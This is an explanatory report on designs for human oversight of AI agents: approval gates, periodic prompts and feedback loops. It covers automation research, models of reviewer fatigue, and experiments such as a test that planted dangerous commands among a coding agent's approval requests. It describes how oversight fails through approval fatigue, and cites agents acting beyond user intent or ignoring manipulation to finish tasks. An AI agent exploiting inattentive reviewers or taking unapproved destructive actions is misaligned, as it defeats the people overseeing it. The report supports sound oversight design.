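# Approval gates, periodic prompts and feedback loops: designs for keeping users involved with AI systems, and what they cost

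## The three designs and the problem they are meant to solve

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can check what the system does, correct it and stop it. Many AI products are meant to secure this by giving users something to do in the interface, and most use one or more of three designs. An approval gate is a point at which the system must stop until a person approves the next step. A periodic prompt is a message that appears at intervals, whatever the system is doing, to check or restore the user's attention. A feedback loop lets users rate, correct or undo what the system did, and some developers also use those responses to change how the system behaves later. All three add friction, meaning any step that takes the user time or effort. The dispute is over whether this friction makes users more careful or only slower and more irritated.

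AI agents have intensified the dispute because they carry out tasks in many steps and act on files, websites or accounts. A chatbot's mistake usually stays on the screen as text. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, points out that the same mistake in a live system can delete a file or leak a secret. A user who learns of the mistake afterwards may be unable to undo it.

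### One task and seven points of contact

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the duplicates in a shared project folder of 400 files, sort the rest, and email a client a short report on the contents. The agent could make two serious mistakes. It could delete the only signed copy of a contract, mistaking it for a duplicate, or send the report to the wrong address.

The most thorough design requires approval of each action. Before every deletion, every move and the final email, the agent shows an approval request, a single message that asks for a yes. If the user goes to lunch, the work waits. The agent shows the user both the contract and the wrong address, along with several hundred harmless steps.

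With plan approval, the agent lists its intended steps (delete duplicates, sort by year, email the report) and the user approves the list once, before work begins. The user reads far less, but the agent may write the plan before it has opened most of the files, and the user can't tell from "delete duplicates" that the contract will be among them. Chen and colleagues note that relevant facts about a software environment may be hidden or already out of date when an agent plans, and that new permission prompts can appear afterwards. Users may also trust the plan too much. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that several treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did.

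A risk-based gate requires approval only for actions judged risky or hard to undo. The sorting runs without interruption, while permanent deletions and the email wait for the user's approval. Somebody must first decide which actions count as risky, and the type of action is a poor guide. Chen and colleagues class even a mouse click as high-risk when it confirms a destructive step. If the rule wrongly classes the deletion of the contract as routine, the user never sees an approval request.

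A periodic prompt is a message sent at fixed intervals, say every twenty minutes, to check whether the user is still following the work. It may arrive during the sorting and miss the harmful deletion by fifteen minutes. If the user doesn't answer, the designer can have the agent continue, which makes the prompt only a reminder, or pause until the user does.

The user can also interrupt, for example by pressing stop after seeing a strange line in the agent's log. This is a kind of feedback loop, because an interruption is an early correction. It protects only people who watch, and the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched an agent while it was running. Stopping can also create more work. One of the developers found that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

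Users can rate or undo the work after the system has done it. A thumbs-down will not restore the deleted contract, but it may improve later tasks if the developer or the system uses it. An undo can restore the contract if the folder keeps deleted files, but it can do little about an email that the wrong person has already read.

| Design | Who starts the exchange | When it comes | If the user does nothing |
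|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent | Before every action | The agent waits |
| Plan approval | The agent | Before the first action | Work does not begin |
| Risk-based gate | The agent, or a rule outside it | Before actions judged risky | The risky action waits |
| Periodic prompt | A clock | At intervals | Work continues or pauses, as the designer chose |
| Interruption | The user | At any time during the work | Work continues |
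| Rating | The user, sometimes after a request | After the work | The result stands |
| Undo | The user | After the work | The result stands, and the chance to undo may expire |

The designs differ most in the last column. A gate blocks the action until the user approves it, so the danger is that an inattentive user approves it without checking. With a feedback loop, a mistake goes through unless the user responds.

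### How attention fails

Psychologists have several words for the inattentive user, and the words are not interchangeable.

Complacency is checking an automated system less closely than its errors warrant. For example, after ten clean-ups without a mistake, a user might stop opening the files that an agent has marked as duplicates. This can be complacency even if nothing goes wrong, because the term describes how closely the user checks. But skipping the check may be a sensible use of time if the system almost never fails and its failures do little harm.

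Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Suppose an agent's report gives the project budget as €40,000, but the files list it as €400,000, and the user forwards the report. Complacency often leads to overreliance, but a user can also study the report line by line, find it convincing and accept the wrong figure. "Automation bias" is the common name for the tendency behind such errors. It covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no warning.

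Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated message. By the sixtieth box asking whether to delete a file, the user reaches for the key before taking in the file name. Repetition alone can cause this, even in someone who distrusts the agent. Much of the evidence comes from security warnings on ordinary computers.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how well people detect rare events as they spend longer watching for them. For example, a user who has followed the scrolling log for forty minutes overlooks the one line that records a deletion outside the folder. Watching the log has worn the user down, even though no box has appeared and nobody has asked for a decision.

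Approval fatigue, a term often used in discussing agents, is the habit of approving requests without reading them after many have been harmless. Habituation contributes to it because the approval box looks familiar, and complacency does because the record so far makes reading the box seem a waste of time.

The distinctions matter because fixing one of these failures can cause another. A periodic prompt breaks up a long watch, but it is itself a repeated message. Approving each action gives the user something to do besides watching, but it also produces those sixty boxes. If the system asks less often, each request stays unusual, but the user knows less about the work when one comes.

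### Origins in control rooms and under the sea

Engineers met the same trade-offs decades before AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how the operator's job changes with the degree of automation. The report became known for its ten levels of automation, which range from the human doing the whole job to the computer doing it and deciding whether to tell anyone. Three levels in the middle correspond closely to the designs above. At level five, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves, which is an approval gate. At level six, it chooses an action and informs the human in time to interrupt it. The main difference from level five is that the action goes ahead if the human doesn't respond. At level seven, the computer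 does the job and reports afterwards, when the human can only rate the result or undo it.

The scale classifies arrangements but does not predict which works best. Later researchers hoped that the intermediate levels would work best. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experimental study of a dynamic control task, describes these levels as a proposed way to keep operators involved. Involved operators should understand the situation better and perform less badly when they have to take over after a period outside the work. Approval gates are based on much the same hope.

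*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals with process plants and, in places, flight decks, gives reasons to doubt that people can monitor automation effectively. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. One of those tasks is monitoring the automation. Bainbridge draws on vigilance studies going back to 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for rare faults, and someone must then notice when the alarm fails.

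Plant managers already had a remedy resembling the periodic prompt, which was to require the operator to keep a log of the readings. Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Similarly, if a user can answer a prompt without thinking, the answer shows little more than that someone was there.

The paper also argues that an operator who has to step in suddenly must decide on minimal information. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who steps in suddenly has no such preparation. An approval request can put a user in the same position, for example when an agent has worked alone for forty minutes and the user must then answer yes or no about one file.

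A deeper problem is that even an attentive user may be unable to judge the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called it impossible for a human to tell which decisions to accept when the computer has taken over because human judgement was not good enough. That conclusion is too strong for the folder example, where the user may know at a glance that the contract matters, although the agent compares files much faster. A person can also recognise a bad outcome without being able to redo the work. Bainbridge's conclusion applies more strongly where the user cannot judge the result either.

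Some of Bainbridge's advice carries over well to AI systems. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even when this is less efficient. Alarms help, but too many red lights confuse the operator, and a risk-based gate that opens too often may do the same. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operator made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and industrial experience and does not test any design. The paper's half-hour limit comes from people watching displays on which very little happened, so it should not be used to schedule prompts in an app.

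Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which psychologists had mostly treated separately, and explained both through attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. People hand work to AI agents so they can do something else in the meantime, which means they normally use agents under the conditions that produce complacency.

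### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. The article does not require approval gates in general. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control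 and asylum. As of December 2026, none of these requirements apply yet. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites late technical standards and late national arrangements among the difficulties it addresses. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, counts only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. An agent that tidies an office folder would probably fall outside both high-risk groups, so the companies that make most everyday agents can still choose the design themselves.

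### What counts as success

Four measures help determine whether a design works: the share of bad actions the user catches, the share of good actions the user wrongly stops, the time lost, and how users rate the design. The time lost includes both the user's reading time and the minutes an agent sits idle waiting for an answer. Ratings matter in practice because a gate catches nothing once people switch it off. No measure is enough alone, since a user who refuses every request catches all the bad actions but gets no work done.

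The approval rate, the share of requests that users approve, is not on the list, although it is often the easiest figure for a company to collect. In a hypothetical set of 200 approval requests, 2 are for harmful actions.

| User | Requests approved | Bad actions caught | Good actions wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 of 2 | 0 of 198 |
| Reads carefully, makes one mistake | 197 of 200 (98.5%) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 198 |
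| Refuses three requests at random, all harmless | 197 of 200 (98.5%) | 0 of 2 | 3 of 198 |

The careful user and the random one have the same approval rate. One caught everything and the other caught nothing. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are bad, *c* the share of bad ones caught and *w* the share of good ones wrongly stopped, then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*w*.

When *p* is 1%, catching every bad action lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point compared with catching none, and a slight change in *w* can hide that difference. A high approval rate in a coding agent's records is therefore consistent with both blind clicking and careful reading of requests that were nearly all harmless. A low rate is no better as evidence, since the agent may just keep proposing bad actions.

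Measuring *c* requires knowing which requests were bad. Experimenters can arrange this by planting bad actions among the good ones, but planted bad actions are usually more common than real ones, and people who see a bad request every tenth time have more reason to stay alert than people who see one once a month. Records of real use have a realistic rate of bad requests but seldom label them, and a harmful action that nobody noticed leaves no refusal in the log.

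If the careful user in the table spends ten seconds on each of the 200 requests, reviewing them all takes about 33 minutes, or nearly 17 minutes for each of the two bad actions stopped. That is worthwhile if one of those actions would have deleted the only signed contract, but not if both would have deleted files that the user could have restored from the bin in a few seconds.

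## Models of when asking a person makes a system safer

Whether an approval request is worth the user's time depends on how likely it is to prevent a loss and how large that loss would be. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *q* the chance that the user catches it if it is, *L* the loss avoided by stopping it and *c* the cost of the interruption. (The approval-rate formula above used *c* for the catch rate, which is *q* here.) If the system doesn't ask, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, but the interruption costs *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if

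*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that one action in a thousand is harmful, that the user catches 14% of harmful actions, and that reading a request takes 20 seconds, which costs $0.33 at $60 an hour. The 14% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes a company test where 143 of 1,053 paid testers stopped a dangerous command planted among a coding agent's approval requests. If a harmful action would cost $1,000, the request prevents an average loss of $0.14, less than half of what it costs, so the system shouldn't ask. If the action would cost $100,000, the request prevents an average loss of $14 and is worth making. The request breaks even when a harmful action would cost about $2,400.

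A designer can also make a request worthwhile by raising *q*. In the $1,000 case, the expected loss without a request is $1, so the request would save more than it costs if the user caught more than a third of harmful actions.

The rule leaves out the fact that users sometimes stop good actions and can take a long time to respond. If they stop 1% of good actions, and each mistake costs $5, the average request costs about five cents more. If the user is at lunch, the agent waits far longer than 20 seconds.

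It also compares asking with doing nothing, although a system may have a cheaper check available. In the same test, an automatic reviewer (a second AI model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person) blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of the 1,053 that it would have allowed. Asking a user to approve every action as well would therefore catch only another 0.6% of harmful ones. If a harmful action caused a loss of $100,000, each request would prevent an average of $0.57 of loss, slightly more than its cost. If the loss were $10,000, each request would prevent about six cents.

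### Asking as a third option

The rule simplifies an older approach. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied decision theory to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help with a message. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead, depending on which option had the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

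The values below are invented to show how this works, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| | User wants the help | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if the probability that the user wants help is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 86%, and go ahead if it is higher. Horvitz notes that the thresholds shift with the user's attention. If the user is focused on other work and an unwanted question is worth only 0.4, the program should ask only between 40% and 80%. LookOut let users set the two thresholds.

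LookOut had to infer what the user wanted, and the user's answer to that question was close to final. Approval requests often require the user to judge whether an action is safe, and the user can get that wrong. The simple rule therefore needs *q*, which is not a separate term in Horvitz's equations.

Some questions also take more effort to answer than others. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, assigned each question from an AI agent one unit of "user-attention cost", plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, such as one the user had already answered. On customer-service tasks, agents with no limit asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. A limit of one to three questions cut the attention cost by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Checking each proposed question against the user's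 earlier answers cut the attention cost by another 13%, with little loss of score. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions and judged which took more effort, they agreed with the measure 75% of the time.

However, the users in the tasks were simulated, and the limit did not apply to mandatory confirmations. The results therefore support asking fewer and better clarifying questions, but they don't show that an agent can safely skip approval requests.

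### How more requests can mean less safety

So far *q* has been fixed, so each request could be judged separately. This no longer works if requests use up the attention that later ones need. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* makes this argument about computer security, calling every false alarm or unnecessary interaction a "negative externality", a harm to everything else that competes for the same attention.

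Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, expresses the idea in a formula for reviewers of AI agents:

*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*)).

Here *l* is the number of requests the user has reviewed, and *r*(*l*), which replaces *q*, is the chance that the user catches a harmful action at that point. *C* is the user's capacity, the number of requests they can review before their attention begins to fall. Each request beyond *C* lowers the chance by two percentage points (the 0.02) until it reaches a floor of 20% (the 0.2). With a capacity of 25, the user catches every harmful action in the first 25 requests, has a 50% chance of catching one at request 50, and stays at 20% from request 65 onwards.

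Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, 4 of them dangerous. The system can send all 200 to the user, or use a filter that sends only the 40 that look riskiest and lets the rest run. The filter misses one of the dangerous actions.

| | Positions of the dangerous actions | Chance of catching each | Expected number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 sent | 50, 100, 150, 200 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.1 |
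| Filter sends 40 | 10, 20, 40 | 1, 1, 0.7 | 2.7 |

The user catches more than twice as many dangerous actions when shown a fifth as many requests, even though one dangerous action runs without anyone seeing it. In this model, adding requests makes the system less safe as well as slower.

A designer can also use the formula to estimate the cost of a needless request. In a session of 65 or more requests, one extra harmless request at the start pushes all the others back by one place. For 40 of them, this makes the user two percentage points less likely to catch a harmful action. If each of those 40 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1,000 loss, the added expected loss is 80 cents, more than twice the 33 cents of the user's time. Counting only reading time would therefore badly underestimate *c*.

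The value of an identical request also falls during the session. With the odds and the $1,000 loss unchanged, a request is worth $1 while the user is fresh but 32 cents by the 59th request, slightly less than it costs.

### Turan's test on 125 actions

Turan tested the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying software to a test server, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of the actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block.

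Other reviewers might label them differently. To estimate how much, Turan had AI models play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.52. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if reviewers agreed 70% of the time and chance alone would produce 37.5%, kappa would be 0.52. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much risk to tolerate. This disagreement is a problem for any risk-based gate, because the filter needs an estimate of *p*, and a setting that suits one user may seem reckless to another.

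In the main experiment, fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to a simulated user, and the rest ran. Turan first assumed the user was perfectly reliable and penalized running an action that should have been blocked 50 times as heavily as making a needless request. Asking about almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, because the scores did not separate safe from dangerous actions well enough. Turan then made the simulated user tire according to the formula and looked for the escalation rate, the share of actions sent to the user, that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

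| User's capacity (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the user sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every request for review was worse at every capacity, but this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Turan did not fit the curve to data from people, and no person reviewed any requests in the experiment. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a human study.

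The direction of Turan's curve has some support, since the catch rate in Anthropic's test fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The curve's level looks much too optimistic, because in Turan's model a fresh user catches everything and even an exhausted one catches 20%, more than Anthropic's testers did at their best.

The best escalation rates are also a poor guide to product settings. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as dangerous, including both those that needed approval and those to block. A filter that sends 64% of the actions to the user is therefore sending about as many as there are dangerous ones. In ordinary work, perhaps one action in a thousand is harmful, so the best rate would probably be far lower.

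### What research on learning to defer adds

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses automatic alarms and the people who respond to them as a single system, in settings such as factories, cockpits and power plants. It uses signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell signals from noise from how readily the observer reports a signal. Learning to defer, a related field in machine learning, develops methods for training a system to decide some cases itself and pass others to a person.

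In the simplest approach, a model hands a person any case it is unsure about. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to work by Chow in 1970. But the person may be even worse at those cases. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, also estimates how likely the person is to be right and gives the case to whichever of the two is more likely to decide correctly. A filter's uncertainty is therefore not enough reason for an approval gate to ask the user. If the user can't tell a harmful database command from a safe one, the system needs a different check.

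Alves and colleagues account for the limited number of cases each person can review. If one expert is better than the model and all the other experts on every case, a rule that chooses the best decision-maker for each case separately sends every case to that expert, who can't review them all. Their method, DeCCaF, sets a maximum number of cases for each person and finds the best assignment for a whole batch at once. It also gives different weights to different errors, such as accepting a fraudulent bank-account application and rejecting an honest one. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of errors by an average of 8.4%, although in one of the six scenarios it did no better than assigning cases at random.

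The tests gave each analyst and the AI model roughly a tenth of the cases, so they show the benefit of choosing who reviews which case but provide little evidence about how much a person should review. The principle still applies to a single user. If 60 actions are each worth asking about under the expected-value rule, but the user can review only 25 properly, the system should ask about the 25 with the highest *p* × *q* × *L*.

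In DeCCaF, experts are assumed to be as accurate on their last case as on their first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, and Turan credits them with the idea of a reviewer who tires. Their system, FALCON, tracks how many cases the person has already reviewed. It learns from repeated simulated sessions that sending the person a case now will make later reviews worse, so it may withhold a fairly hard case to save the person's attention for a harder one. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up, then declines and levels off at a lower accuracy.

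The benefit depended on how quickly the person tired. In tests on one set of images, with accuracy averaged over every possible division of the work between person and AI, FALCON scored 72.4% with a person who tired rapidly, against 67.4% for the best older method. With a person who stayed accurate, the scores were 79.6% and 78.8%, and dividing the work no longer beat giving it all to one of them. The people were also simulated in these tests, though one test used a fatigue curve from an older study of mammogram readers, in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

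### Assumptions that would reverse the conclusion

A larger study of mammogram readers, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no such fall. It covered 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in the English screening programme. Cancer detection did not change over as many as 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. False alarms became less common, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case. These were trained specialists who set their own pace and chose their own breaks, so the results may not apply to a user interrupted during other work. They do show that people don't always miss more when they review many cases in a row, most of them harmless.

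If the user's reliability doesn't fall during a session, a filter can't increase the number of dangerous actions they catch. Suppose the user always catches half of the dangerous actions they see. They would catch two on average if they reviewed all 200 actions from the earlier example, and 1.5 if they reviewed only the filtered 40. The filter would still save time, but the user would have no chance to stop the dangerous actions it withheld.

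Rest could have the same effect. Turan's formula counts requests but ignores time, so it treats 200 requests in an afternoon like 200 in a month. If the user reviewed the 200 requests in eight sessions of 25 and recovered fully between sessions, the formula would predict that the user catches all four dangerous actions. FALCON resets fatigue between sessions to imitate a night's sleep, but it allows no recovery during a session.

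The advantage of asking less also depends on how well the filter picks out dangerous actions. If the system picked 40 of the 200 actions at random, they would include 0.8 dangerous ones on average, and the user would catch about 0.75 of them. Sending all 200 in random order would catch about 1.5, because with random selection most of the dangerous actions would never reach the user. A good filter may also make the user's task harder, since the actions it sends will tend to be the ones that are hard to judge. In Turan's formula, the user judges easy and hard cases equally well, which probably overstates the filter's benefit.

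Users can also choose how closely to check. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this as a game in which an AI agent chooses to act or ask while a human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. Oversight takes place only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee. In the other three combinations the action goes ahead, so asking adds no protection when the human has chosen to trust.

This may give filtering an advantage unrelated to fatigue. In the 200-action example, 2% of the unfiltered requests are dangerous, compared with 7.5% of the filtered ones, so the user has nearly four times as much reason to read each one. But if an automatic reviewer has already blocked most of the dangerous actions, nearly all the remaining requests are safe and the user has less reason to read them.

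Finally, the example treats all dangerous actions as equally bad. Suppose the one the filter missed would have deleted the only signed copy of a contract, at a cost of $100,000, and the other three would have cost $1,000 each. Sending the user only the filtered requests would then prevent $2,700 of loss on average. Sending everything would prevent more than $20,000, even if the contract deletion came up at request 200, where the user has only a 20% chance of noticing it. A filter that ranks actions only by how likely they are to be harmful can miss the most costly ones, so the ranking should also reflect how much harm they would do.

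## Experiments on approving an agent's actions and plans

The calculations above depend on how often a person catches a bad action waiting for approval. Researchers tested this with airline pilots about 25 years before Anthropic tested it with people using a coding agent, and the pilots' mistakes help explain the later results.

### Pilots who had to give consent

Aviation researchers call an approval gate "management by consent". *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that pilots strongly preferred it to arrangements in which the automation can act on its own. They were more willing to let the automation act first when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or thought the task less critical.

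*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well pilots use that control. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in a simulator while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot had to notice in order to make an informed decision about the automation's proposed actions.

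*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance clashes with a regulation, another constraint on the flight or the state of the aircraft. For example, the pilot may be told to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance may be fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the job in an unexpected way.

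The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a case involving the 757's flight computer. When a pilot selected a new runway, the computer also deleted the altitude limits stored for the descent, and pilots often failed to notice. It deleted them because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, but if the new runway was parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expected the aircraft to meet those limits.

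Olson and Sarter attribute such misses to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Pilots of highly automated aircraft check the readings that would confirm what they expect rather than scanning every instrument, so the automation can take an extra action where they aren't looking. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page containing the evidence of an error still missed it, which Olson blames on a cluttered layout full of similar numbers.

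Experience and distrust of the automation did not reliably protect pilots from missing problems. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation behaving inappropriately. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and didn't yet have enough experience to make up for it. Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, which appears to cover the same experiment, lists low trust in automation and high trust in air traffic control among the causes of missed conflicts.

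The automation could also weaken the pilots' judgement by doing the preparation for them. One system in the simulator loaded clearances directly into the flight computer and the autopilot's control panel. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, they responded late or investigated the wrong problem, such as a suspected fault in the autopilot.

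An AI agent's approval request can create the same difficulty, as "delete duplicates" does in the shared-folder task. The pilots' results suggest that a request should list any changes the action will make beyond what the user asked for, because people are least likely to check for those.

### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

A coding agent's approval request can show the command itself, so the user doesn't have to search through pages as on a flight computer. Even so, most participants in Anthropic's 2026 experiment approved a dangerous command.

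Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text differed, so approval did no damage. Anthropic also tested its automatic reviewer on the same commands.

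The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands (rounded to 14% in the earlier calculations), and the reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts are enough to calculate how many commands both stopped.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those that it allowed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, instead of 6. Commands that got past the reviewer were also harder for people to catch, so a person adds less protection to an automatic reviewer than the testers' overall rate of 13.6% suggests.

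In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents on websites with "dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate users, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. People also fell for dark patterns, but because they took mental shortcuts or complied out of habit. When people could watch an agent and approve or veto its actions, they avoided more of the dark patterns, although supervision also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. A human check can therefore help when the person and the agent have different weaknesses.

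Anthropic's 13.6% has a sampling margin of error of only about two percentage points either way, because the number of testers was large. How far the figure applies to other people and settings is much less certain.

Anthropic sells the coding agent that contains the automatic reviewer, and it published these results in the announcement that made the reviewer the default, which is a reason for caution about the 89% in particular. The test used clearly dangerous commands, which the reviewer is built to block, and a person may do better when the danger depends on something only the owner knows. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked, or how many harmless requests testers refused, in the experiment.

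The company's interest explains less of the testers' poor performance, but the setting may explain some of it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people have little reason to protect files they know exist only for a study. The evaluation could also have had the opposite effect, since people may take more care than usual when they know someone is assessing them. The experiment can't separate these effects.

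Showing each tester only one dangerous command kept such commands rare, so testers couldn't learn to expect them. But it also meant the study measured each person only once. Its results don't show whether the 143 who stopped the command were reliably careful or happened to be looking at the right moment, or whether the other 910 would have caught a second one.

Giving each tester only one command also limits what the decline during a session can show. The testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% while the reviewer's stayed flat, but the testers' figures compare different people at different points, so they don't track changes in any one person's attention. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the command. If faster workers got through more requests, a larger share of the late group would have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Approval fatigue is still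 a plausible explanation, but a firmer test would randomize the command's position and make every session long enough to reach the latest one.

### What approving a plan changes

When users approve each action, they have to catch bad actions one at a time. Involving them in the plan may make the agent less likely to attempt bad actions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four strategies for supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not as strongly improve participants' ability to stop such an action once it became visible.

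This combination can still make the work safer, because it leaves fewer harmful actions for the user to catch. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of an agent's actions are harmful and the user catches 30% of those, so 7% of all actions do damage. If planning halves the share of harmful actions and the catch rate stays the same, that 7% falls to 3.5%. Without planning, the user would have to catch 65% of harmful actions to get the same result. A designer therefore shouldn't judge plan approval only by how well users step in later.

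The participants' accounts also help to explain why later intervention was difficult. Besides having suitable controls, participants had to recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement. The pilots had the same problem, since being able to refuse was of little use when they saw no reason to do so. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found no strategy that was best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and those depended on the context.

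Taking part in the planning may not help users develop appropriate trust either, where they accept an assistant's work when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A 2025 study by He and colleagues looked at assistants that write a plan and then execute it, and found that involving users in the planning did not support this kind of trust (cited in Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The assistant may still make mistakes when it carries out a sensible plan that the user has approved.

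*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used a decision-theoretic model to choose when an agent should ask for confirmation during a task. In the experiment, 48 participants monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Confirmations along the way cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

Interrupting the user for an extra check can save time by catching a mistake before more steps build on it. Suppose a ten-step task goes wrong at step three and every later step depends on the result. A user who checks only at the end must have eight steps redone, while one who also checks after step five must have only three redone. If the user misses the mistake at step five, the extra check only adds delay.

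### Sensible steps and wrong answers

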